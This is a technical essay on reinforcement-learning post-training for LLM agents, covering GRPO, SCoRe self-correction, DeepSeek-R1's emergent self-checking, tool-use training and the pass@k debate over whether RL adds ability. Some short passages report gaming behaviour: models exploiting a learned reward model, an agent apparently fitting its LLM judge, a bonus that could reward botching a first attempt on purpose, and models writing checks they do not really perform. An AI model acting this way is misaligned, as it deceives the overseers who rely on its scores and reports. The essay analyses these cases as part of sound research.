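Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, write the aim of this training as maximising

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\tau$ is a trajectory, and $R(\tau)$ is its reward, which might be 1 if the final program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages over the trajectories that a model with those weights produces in a given scaffold.

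To improve $J$, the training program needs to know which way to move the weights. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the model's probabilities for its own outputs, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$ in the notation of the first section, and the probabilities of whatever the scaffold and the outside world did in reply. Only the model's factors depend on $\theta$, so the others drop out of the gradient:

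$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\Big].$$

The program runs the model, then raises the probability of each output in proportion to the reward for the whole run.

The sum contains no term for tool outputs. But the training program receives a trajectory as one long string of tokens, with the model's commands and the tool's replies mixed together, and a program that doesn't separate them will train on both. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a model trained this way learns to predict a search engine's output as if the model had chosen it. Developers therefore use a mask, which multiplies each token's contribution by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if it came from a tool.

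Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained a model to use a search engine, with and without the mask. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it answered 43.1% of questions correctly when trained with the mask and 34.3% when trained without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found a much smaller difference with another model, 36.1% against 34.5%. The formula doesn't explain a result from *SSRL* (2025), in which the model wrote the "search results" itself, from memory. By the argument above, those tokens belong in the sum, but masking them still improved performance. Long passages of recalled text may add noise to the updates, but that is a guess.

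### The group as a yardstick

Multiplying by the raw reward works poorly, because a reward of 1 means little on a task the model nearly always solves and a lot on one it nearly always fails. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by running the model several times on the same task. If the $G$ runs earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each run's advantage is

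$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and $A_i$ takes the place of the reward in the update. Outputs in better-than-average runs become more probable and outputs in worse-than-average runs less so. The older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward is still to come. GRPO does without it. Both methods limit how far a single update can move the probabilities, and GRPO usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

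The failing unit test from the first section shows how such a group can teach a model to repair its work. Suppose the test expects 0 for an empty list, and four runs all begin with the same faulty edit, which returns nothing.

| Run | After the faulty edit | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | Runs the test, which fails; reports that it has finished | 0 | −0.58 |
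| C | Runs the test, which fails; writes "it expects 0", edits again, passes | 1 | +1.73 |
| D | Runs the test, which fails; edits an unrelated function and stops | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the advantages in the last column. Every token in run C gets +1.73, including the tokens of the faulty edit. But the same edit, in the same context, also appears in the three failed runs, so its four contributions add up to zero. (Some versions of GRPO divide each run's contribution by its length, which makes the cancellation only approximate.) Running the test appears in B, C and D, for a total of +0.58. The line where the model works out what the test required appears only in C, so its total is +1.73. The reward function checked only the final program, but training most strongly reinforced noticing the error and repairing it.

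This depends on run C having happened. If all four runs fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same is true if all four succeed.

### Why long runs are harder

If run A instead gets the edit right at once and stops without testing, two of the four runs succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The correct first edit and the repair in run C each get +1. Running the test now gets a total of −1 because it appears in one successful run and two failed ones, although it did no harm in any of them.

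Such accidents average out over many groups, but this takes longer as runs get longer because, as Kim and colleagues point out, GRPO gives every step in a run the same advantage. In a run of a hundred commands, one decisive observation gets the same advantage as ninety-nine routine or mistaken steps. PPO's second network could in principle distinguish them, but it would have to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer, which *DeepSeek-R1* argues is inherently difficult.

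Most remedies are meant to give more detailed feedback on where a run went right or wrong. One algorithm that Kim and colleagues describe, GiGPO, adds a separate advantage for each step. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) lists others. ARPO starts new branches at points where the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread, and E-GRPO gives a research agent partial rewards for finding key names along the way. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* ranks failed runs by how close they came to success, so the model can still learn from a group in which every run fails. Each of these methods brings back some of the judgement that a reward for the outcome alone avoids, because somebody has to decide what counts as being close to success.

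The altered group also shows that a model can earn the reward either by correcting its mistakes or by not making them. Both are good, but training can teach a model to avoid mistakes without ever teaching it to correct them.

### SCoRe: training a second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They worked in the setting where prompting had failed, in which the model gets a fixed instruction to make a second attempt and no outside signal. Their method is called SCoRe. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, as percentages of those problems.

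| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitating constructed pairs, wrong then right | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
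| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

When a model was trained to imitate only successful corrections, its training data had no examples of right answers left unchanged, and it made even more right answers wrong than before. Adding such examples mostly taught it to leave every answer unchanged. In the last imitation experiment, it corrected no wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

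They also found that the mistakes in the training data differed from the model's own. The data contained first attempts by the original model, and as training on the constructed pairs continued, the model got better at correcting those attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by using fresh attempts from the current model, but it didn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second attempt in the ordinary way, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't grow.

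SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty holds the first attempt close to the original model's. The model cannot collect the reward by answering better straight away, so it has to change its answers. In the second stage both attempts earn a reward, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each 1 or 0, and the second attempt earns an extra

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

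where $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. Repairing a wrong answer brings a bonus of $\alpha$ and spoiling a right one costs $\alpha$. On paper this has an awkward side effect. A model that is right twice earns 2 in total, while a model that fails and then repairs its answer earns $1+\alpha$, which is more if $\alpha$ exceeds 1, so it could pay to botch the first attempt. There is no sign that this happened, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with the bonus and without it.

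After SCoRe, the model's second attempt at mathematics problems was 4.4 points better than its first, whereas the untrained model's had been 11.2 points worse. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from leaving right answers alone and only 1.2 from more repairs. The trained model spoiled 2% of its right answers, down from 30%, and repaired 14.5% of its wrong ones, up from about 10%. On mathematics, then, SCoRe mainly taught the model when not to change an answer. Repairs increased more on programming. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired roughly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, and its score after training rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

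Leaving out the first stage cut the mathematics gain from 4.4 points to 2.2, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6. These are differences of only 11 and 9 problems out of 500, so they support the design but don't prove that each part is necessary. Reinforcement learning on single answers gives a clearer comparison. It produced the best first attempts (61.8%), but its second attempts were 2.4 points worse than its first.

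SCoRe trained the skill of correction but not the initiative, because the fixed instruction still asked for the second attempt.

### DeepSeek-R1: checking without being told

DeepSeek's training led its model to iterate without being asked. In the cleanest experiment in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek made a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, with no imitation stage first. The prompt contained instructions to think first, then answer, and to put each part between certain tags, but no mention of checking, retrying or considering alternatives.

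The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to use of the tags. DeepSeek checked results with simple rules, comparing a final number with the known answer or running a program against test cases. It avoided using a neural network to assign these rewards because models learn to exploit such a network's weaknesses in long training. It saw this happen elsewhere in the project, when the score from a model that judged helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

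GRPO compared 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 training steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was rare early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. In one answer from the middle of training, the model stops partway through its algebra, writes that this is an "aha moment" and returns to the original equation.

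*DeepSeek-R1* goes too far in attributing the longer thinking solely to the model's own adaptation. At about step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the report says that length and accuracy both jumped at that point. The late surge in the use of "wait" falls in the same stretch of training. Longer responses also have more room for every word, so a count of reflective words exaggerates the change in how often the model reflected per page. The initial training data contained a good deal of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had already seen such text. The main result still holds, because a reward for correct answers greatly increased checking, although neither the prompt nor the reward mentioned it.

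R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one line of thought. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, by alternating imitation and reinforcement learning. The first round of imitation, on a few thousand readable examples, improved instruction-following, but the next version scored only 59.0% on AIME. Later rounds brought the score back up, to 79.8% for R1.

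Imitation did much better when the examples came from a model that already checked its work. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, while a Qwen model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. The examples were very different from those used by Kumar and colleagues, whose finding appears to be the opposite. Theirs came from a model that was bad at correcting itself, and each one joined two complete answers. R1's examples show doubts, checks and changes of direction within a single answer.

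### Learning to use tools

R1 checked its work only by writing more text, and at its release it couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. Search-R1 applied the same training method to a model that could search. Jin and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B in its prompt that it could search Wikipedia any number of times, and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model searched more as training went on, and its final average across the seven benchmarks was 43.1%.

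Neither access to Wikipedia nor training in reasoning accounts for that figure by itself. An untrained model with the results of one search per question pasted into its prompt scored 30.4%. A model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, but without a search engine, scored 27.6%. Two methods that prompted an untrained model to search repeatedly scored 23.9% and 20.6%, which is worse than the single search. These were small models from 2024, and a current model needs far less help to use a search engine sensibly.

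The training loop also included a prompted retry. If the model produced neither a valid search nor an answer, code added the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the model's own text and let it continue. A model trained to iterate may therefore have had code to restart it during training.

A model can learn to iterate without writing more text. *ReTool* (2025) trained a model to write and run code while it reasoned, so a short program could replace a page of arithmetic. During reinforcement learning, the model began to correct its own faulty code, yet its responses became about 40% shorter.

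By 2026 the runs had become much longer. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trained coding agents inside two full scaffolds. The average number of tool-calling turns per task rose from 69.9 to 106.7 in the OpenHands SDK and from 63.6 to 76.9 in Claude Code. In both, the agents ran test suites more often and produced fewer malformed commands. In OpenHands, they also shifted from inspecting files through the terminal towards using a dedicated viewing command, while in Claude Code they used the dedicated file tools somewhat less. Training evidently strengthened testing in general, along with some habits that fit only one set of tools.

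*KLong* (2026) trained an agent on PaperBench, where the agent reads research papers, writes code and runs experiments, and found that its score rose with the number of turns, which suggests that the extra turns were not just wandering. The score came from a language model working through a list of criteria, and the same judge supplied the rewards, so the agent may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. *KLong* compared its judge with the benchmark's original one and found that both ranked three models in the same order, but two unrelated judges would do so one time in six.

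Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to take notes. In the Reflexion scaffold described in the previous section, code prompted the model for a note after every failed trial and set how many notes to keep. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) gave agents ordinary file commands and rewarded them for success on tasks too long for their context. The agents learned to save information in files and read it back without anything outside the model telling them when.

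Runs of this length are a problem for GRPO, because a group isn't complete until its slowest run has ended. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that stores unfinished runs and resumes them in a later round. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), Ruan, Lin and colleagues drop the group and train on individual runs as they finish. They also penalize length and tool errors, which suggests that developers now have to discourage some of the iteration that training produces.

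### Loops inside the network

In every case so far, a model iterates by writing something and reading it again. The looped, or recurrent-depth, transformers described in the first section instead repeat some of their layers. They need no reward for iterating, because the program runs the loop whatever the input. Training has to make each pass improve on the last.

The clearest examples are small networks built for puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer, from a few examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In 2025 the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 40.3% on it with 27 million parameters, compared with the billions in a language model. It had two networks, one for a high-level state and one for a low-level state that changed more often, and an outer loop that fed the result back in to refine it. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance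 on ARC-AGI* (August 2025), ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, examined whether the hierarchy or the loop was responsible for the score.

The Tiny Recursive Model, from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, bears on the same question. It keeps the loop and replaces the two networks with one. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it, the network holds a current answer $y$ and a hidden state $z$ for a puzzle $x$:

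```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat n times:
        z = network(x, y, z)
    y = network(y, z)
return y
```

The model without a hierarchy has about 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, but only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, but it shows that a network can do at least as well without one.

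These networks fall between the two kinds of iteration. The loop counts as prompted under the removal test, because it is a few lines of ordinary code and disappears when someone deletes them. But the networks were trained with that loop running, and there is no reason to expect the same code to help a network trained to answer in a single pass.

### What an observer sees

A reasoning model needs very little prompting to iterate. R1 does best when the user states the problem, specifies the output format and adds nothing else. Worked examples, which got 2022 models to reason at all, consistently made R1 perform worse. An evaluator who reuses an old prompt full of examples may therefore underestimate a newer model.

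The model also adjusts how much work it does to suit the task, without needing outside code to set the amount. On mathematics competitions from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% of the problems with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It tends to use fewer than 100 when asked for 1+1. A scaffold that always makes five attempts puts the same effort into easy and hard problems.

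The model's effort only loosely matches the difficulty of the question, though. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model still overthinks simple questions and sometimes follows a wrong line of reasoning to the end on hard ones, despite checking its work. Starting over can then help more than thinking longer. On AIME, R1 was right in 79.8% of single attempts, and at least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems. Taking a vote over the 64 attempts, an old form of scaffolding, raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, even though the model had already learned to check itself.

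## Whether trained iteration adds ability or reliability

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero about five times as accurate on AIME 2024. Training may have enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or the model may already have solved many of them occasionally and training made it solve them most of the time. Testing with one attempt per problem does little to distinguish these explanations, because a problem that a model solves once in fifty tries will nearly always count as a failure. Researchers therefore give many attempts per problem to both the trained model and its base model (the same network before reinforcement learning).

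### Two curves that cross

Suppose a base model solves every problem on a benchmark with probability 0.02 per attempt. After training, it solves 90% of the problems with probability 0.6 and never solves the rest. By the formula for pass@k, the share of problems that each model solves at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{base}(k) = 1-0.98^k, \qquad \text{trained}(k) = 0.9\,(1-0.4^k).$$

With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% and the trained model 54%. The trained model nearly reaches its ceiling of 90% after eight attempts. The base model's score keeps rising, passes the trained model's at 114 attempts and reaches 99.4% at 256. In this example, training added no ability. It made the model 30 times as likely to solve most problems on each attempt, but left it unable to solve one problem in ten that the base model could solve.

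Crossing curves don't rule out new ability, though. The curves would also cross if training made twenty new problems solvable and thirty others unsolvable, so one has to look at which problems each model solves. Even then, no experiment can show that a model would never solve a problem. A model with a 0.01 chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

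In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. For mathematics, they mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and compared each with a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

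The trained models scored higher with one attempt, and the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The paper by Yue and colleagues was a runner-up for a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and many later papers respond to it.

They also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model missed.

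Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 1 attempt and with 256.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 / 256 | Other Omni-MATH problems, 1 / 256 | MATH500, 1 / 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
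| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On the Omni-MATH problems outside the training set, the last 300 steps added 3.2 points with one attempt and cost 4.4 points with 256.

Yue and colleagues' figures support the conclusion that training multiplied single-attempt accuracy while coverage stayed about the same, and that coverage shrank when training continued. They don't support the paper's stronger claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. The paper tested six training algorithms, and on MATH500 all six trained models finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. On the other Omni-MATH problems, three finished above it and three below. Most of these gaps amount to a handful of problems.

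Newer models show a similar pattern. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on 120 AIME problems. With one attempt, the base model solved 10.3% and the trained model 19.8%. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the base model overtook the trained one between 128 and 256 attempts. *What Broke & Why* reports that after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B's score rose by 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 0.667 to 0.633 with 64. It concludes without qualification that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. On a set of 30 problems, such as one year's AIME, that fall would be a single problem.

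In contrast, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from the written reasoning of R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts Yue and colleagues allowed. That makes sense, because R1's solutions come from outside the model, whereas a reward only selects among solutions the model already produces.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of getting the right one within 1,024 attempts. If the base models' successes after many attempts were mostly lucky guesses, the crossing would not be evidence of ability.

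Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model might reach correct answers by luck. They dropped the 12 of 30 AIME problems whose answers the base model could occasionally guess without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked similar. They also read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems (they left out a seventh as ambiguous) and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. By this measure, both models benefited about equally from luck.

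The reading may have been generous. One of the two solutions that they print as examples of the base model's correct reasoning concerns a town whose residents own various items. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It then puts the overlaps at 805, when they come to 905. The two slips cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. (The same solution shows the base model twice noticing an impossible result and starting again, with nothing in the prompt about checking. Some unasked iteration was there before reinforcement learning.)

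*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a 2025 reply, argues for the claim in its title. The claim is plausible because sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and so earns the reward, more often than unsound reasoning, even if nobody grades the steps. If it is right, counting only answers overstates the base model's ability. The programming results are harder to dismiss, because programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves crossed there too.

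### Longer training and combined skills

The training run in the table gives little reason to expect that more steps would help, but it lasted only 450 steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a larger scale could surpass the base model. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can reason through. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reaches an intermediate conclusion, attributing most of the gain from short training to better formatting of answers and finding that sustained training adds a modest improvement in reasoning. It also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when it sampled 64 answers to each, but it also solved 23.5% of them on average with a single sample, so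 these problems were not very hard for it to begin with.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the debate unresolved, argues on theoretical grounds that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary training makes no progress on such problems, but argues that a curriculum can supply the missing structure.

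The argument holds for a single problem, but training on one problem changes the weights the model uses for all the others. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.01. It gets all three right once in a million attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is about 1 in 4,000. Suppose training on easier problems, each needing only one of the steps, then raises the probability for every step to 0.9. The model now solves the three-step problem 73% of the time, without ever having been rewarded for solving it. Anyone testing the whole problem would report a new ability, even though training only made each step more reliable.

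Several experiments look for this effect. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models trained on the game could also solve versions with more numbers and with expression shapes absent from their training, though some lopsided shapes stayed hard. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into two-part ones for training and tested models on three-part ones. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4%, against 40.3% after training on the separate problems, and one with 30 billion scored 78.4% against 58.5%. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that a right-or-wrong reward for the final output worked about as well as a more detailed one.

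These results are the best evidence for new ability, but they are inconclusive. The *Composition-RL* scores are averages over single attempts, and they are compared with the scores of another trained model, not with those of a base model given hundreds of tries. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarizes the earlier work as suggesting that models may learn to combine skills they already have, while it remains unclear how far they can learn entirely new ones.

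### Sampling a base model more cleverly

If training mostly makes good answers more frequent, a scaffold might do the same without changing the weights. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each complete answer $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the base model gives to $x$ and $\alpha = 4$, so that probable answers become much more probable.

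Low temperature, a standard setting, does something similar one token at a time, but the results differ. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Low temperature weights the openings by their total probabilities, $0.4^4$ against $0.6^4$, and picks the first only 16% of the time. Power sampling weights whole answers, $0.4^4$ against $3 \times 0.2^4$, and picks the first 84% of the time, so it favours an opening with one strong continuation over an opening with several weak ones.

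Nobody can compute $p(x)^\alpha$ for every possible answer, so the scaffold approximates it by repeated rewriting:

```
text = ""
repeat until the answer is complete:
    text = text + next 192 tokens from the model
    repeat 10 times:
        new = text, cut at a random point and continued by the model
        with probability A: text = new
```

The rule for accepting a rewrite $x'$ of the text $x$ is

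$$A = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right),$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. The fraction with $q$ corrects for the fact that the scaffold proposes some texts more often than others. The loop uses no verifier and brings in no outside information.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du report these accuracies in percent (GPQA consists of hard science questions):

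| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500, but low temperature alone recovers 67%, so much of the apparent benefit of training came from comparing it with a badly sampled base model. Power sampling also beats the GRPO model on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but that model had trained only on mathematics. With more than one attempt per problem, power sampling solves more of MATH500 than the GRPO model does, and with many attempts its coverage matches the base model's while GRPO's levels off. Power sampling uses almost nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reviews later methods meant to reduce that number.

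Power sampling does poorly on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the AIME problems with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and it did no better overall than always taking the most probable token. On AIME 2024, power sampling with Qwen3-4B scored 9.6%, while the trained model scored 23.1%. The share of AIME answers that broke off without a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Making probable text more probable seems to be enough when the base model is right about half the time, but not when it is right a tenth of the time.

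### Forcing the model to wait

Zhang and colleagues then tested which token choices account for the gain from training. They had the base model write, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to recover 35%. With 256 attempts, the combined model solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It also solved more than the base model, but that difference could be chance. Single-attempt accuracy can apparently improve without a loss of coverage.

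Hardly any of the replacement tokens were words of doubt. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up 2.1% of the replacements, and three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under another fixed rule, all 282 answers that received six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer by itself.

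Muennighoff and colleagues had more success with the same word in *s1* (2025). They fine-tuned a model on a small set of worked solutions, then had code extend its reasoning by adding "Wait" when it was about to stop, which they call budget forcing. The method combines the two kinds of iteration, since the extension is prompted but the model has been trained to use it. The failure of the fixed rules doesn't contradict *s1*, because Zhang and colleagues interrupted a model without that training while it was still working. Their own guess is that reinforcement learning improves a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, which inserting a word by rule can't do.

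### Notes in the scaffold or changes to the weights

An agent can also improve with experience by writing notes, without changing its weights. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares note-writing with weight updates on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. An agent works through 200 puzzles built from 25 rules, and each rule appears eight times, with a new grid each time. The agent loses one point for each demonstration it requests and each wrong answer, and 16 for a failure. Its memory and weights then stay frozen for two tests, one with new grids for the same 25 rules and one with 100 unfamiliar rules. The score is the share of lost points that the agent avoids compared with a copy that kept nothing from one puzzle to the next.

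| Learner | Saved on familiar rules (95% interval) | Saved on unfamiliar rules (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, own notes | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, own notes, expert instructions | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |

The expert instructions told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations and save it. With these instructions, notes worked very well for rules the agent had already met. None of the scaffold methods helped measurably with unfamiliar rules, even when the stronger GLM wrote Qwen's notes and both models had the instructions. Some of the weakness came from the scaffolds. Without the instructions, GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but the scaffold showed it only six notes at a time, chosen before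 the puzzle was known, and these included the right note on 40 of 154 occasions.

Training helped with unfamiliar rules partly because it taught Qwen to operate the scaffold. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles inside the scaffold and 31 in a bare loop with no tools or memory, so the scaffold lowered its score. After training, it solved 47 to 52 inside the scaffold. Roughly 13 points of that gain only brought it up to its untrained bare-loop score, and the rest looks like better puzzle-solving.

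This is not evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability, however, because Qwen was trained to imitate GLM's replies in situations Qwen itself had reached. Lenton and colleagues report that their attempts with reinforcement learning failed. The imitation result fits what Yue and colleagues found with R1 as the teacher. It also shows, at least for one small model and one sequence of puzzles, that the same teacher's knowledge carried over to new problems when it was trained into the weights but not when it was written in notes.

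### When the difference matters

If the owner of the base model that solves every problem with probability 0.02 has a test that costs almost nothing to run and never errs, they can sample until an answer passes. This takes 50 attempts on average, while the trained model needs fewer than two on the problems it can solve. The owner gets the answer either way, and the main difference is the cost of sampling, so it hardly matters in practice whether training added ability or reliability. Formal proofs and code with very thorough tests come close to this case.

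Without a test, the base model returns 49 wrong answers for every right one, and nobody can tell which is right. In such cases, which include legal advice and any action an agent can't undo, reliability is the ability that matters. It matters even more in long runs, because the probabilities of success at each step multiply. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.9 and can't check them finishes correctly 12% of the time, compared with 82% at a probability of 0.99.

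A claim that a trained model has become more useful for such work therefore holds whether training adds ability or reliability. A claim that reinforcement learning will keep extending what models can do depends on training adding ability, and the evidence for and against that is still limited. The pass@k comparisons cover open models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly trained on single answers to mathematics and programming problems. Yue and colleagues suggest that training over many turns in an environment that responds to the model might get past the limit they found, because the model would have new experience to learn from.

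## How prompted procedures become trained ones

Many of the procedures that developers now train into models began as instructions in a prompt. Step-by-step reasoning was the first, and developers have since tried to train more elaborate procedures, such as criticising a draft or handing parts of a task to other agents. How much of a procedure carries over to the trained model depends on which parts were text and which were code, tools or feedback from another source.

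### Recording a scaffold and training on the record

The simplest method is to record the procedure while it works. A developer runs a model $m$ in a scaffold whose prompt contains an instruction $I$, say "check your answer before you finish". On a task $x$, the outputs $a$ come from $\pi_m(a \mid I, x)$. The developer keeps the runs that succeeded, deletes $I$ from the record, and trains the weights $\theta$ to produce the same outputs from the task alone, which means raising

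$$\sum_{\text{kept runs}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

Suppose the model checks its answer in 90% of runs with an instruction to do so and in 5% without it, and that 60% of runs with a check succeed, compared with 40% of runs without one. If only the successful runs with the instruction are kept for training, 93% of them contain a check, and training on them pushes the model's rate of checking without the instruction from 5% towards 93%.

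To test whether training transferred the procedure into the weights, the developer runs the old and new weights, each with and without the instruction. The transfer worked if the new weights without the instruction do about as well as the old weights with it. Counting how often the model checks its work is not enough, because a model can learn to write "let me check that" and then approve whatever it wrote.

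Procedures implemented in code are harder to train into a model. In the first scaffold of the failing-test example, code ran the unit test and pasted the error into the context, so the record contains no command for the model to imitate. The developer has to either add one to the record as if the model had issued it, or give the model a terminal and use reinforcement learning to reward the runs in which it uses the terminal well.

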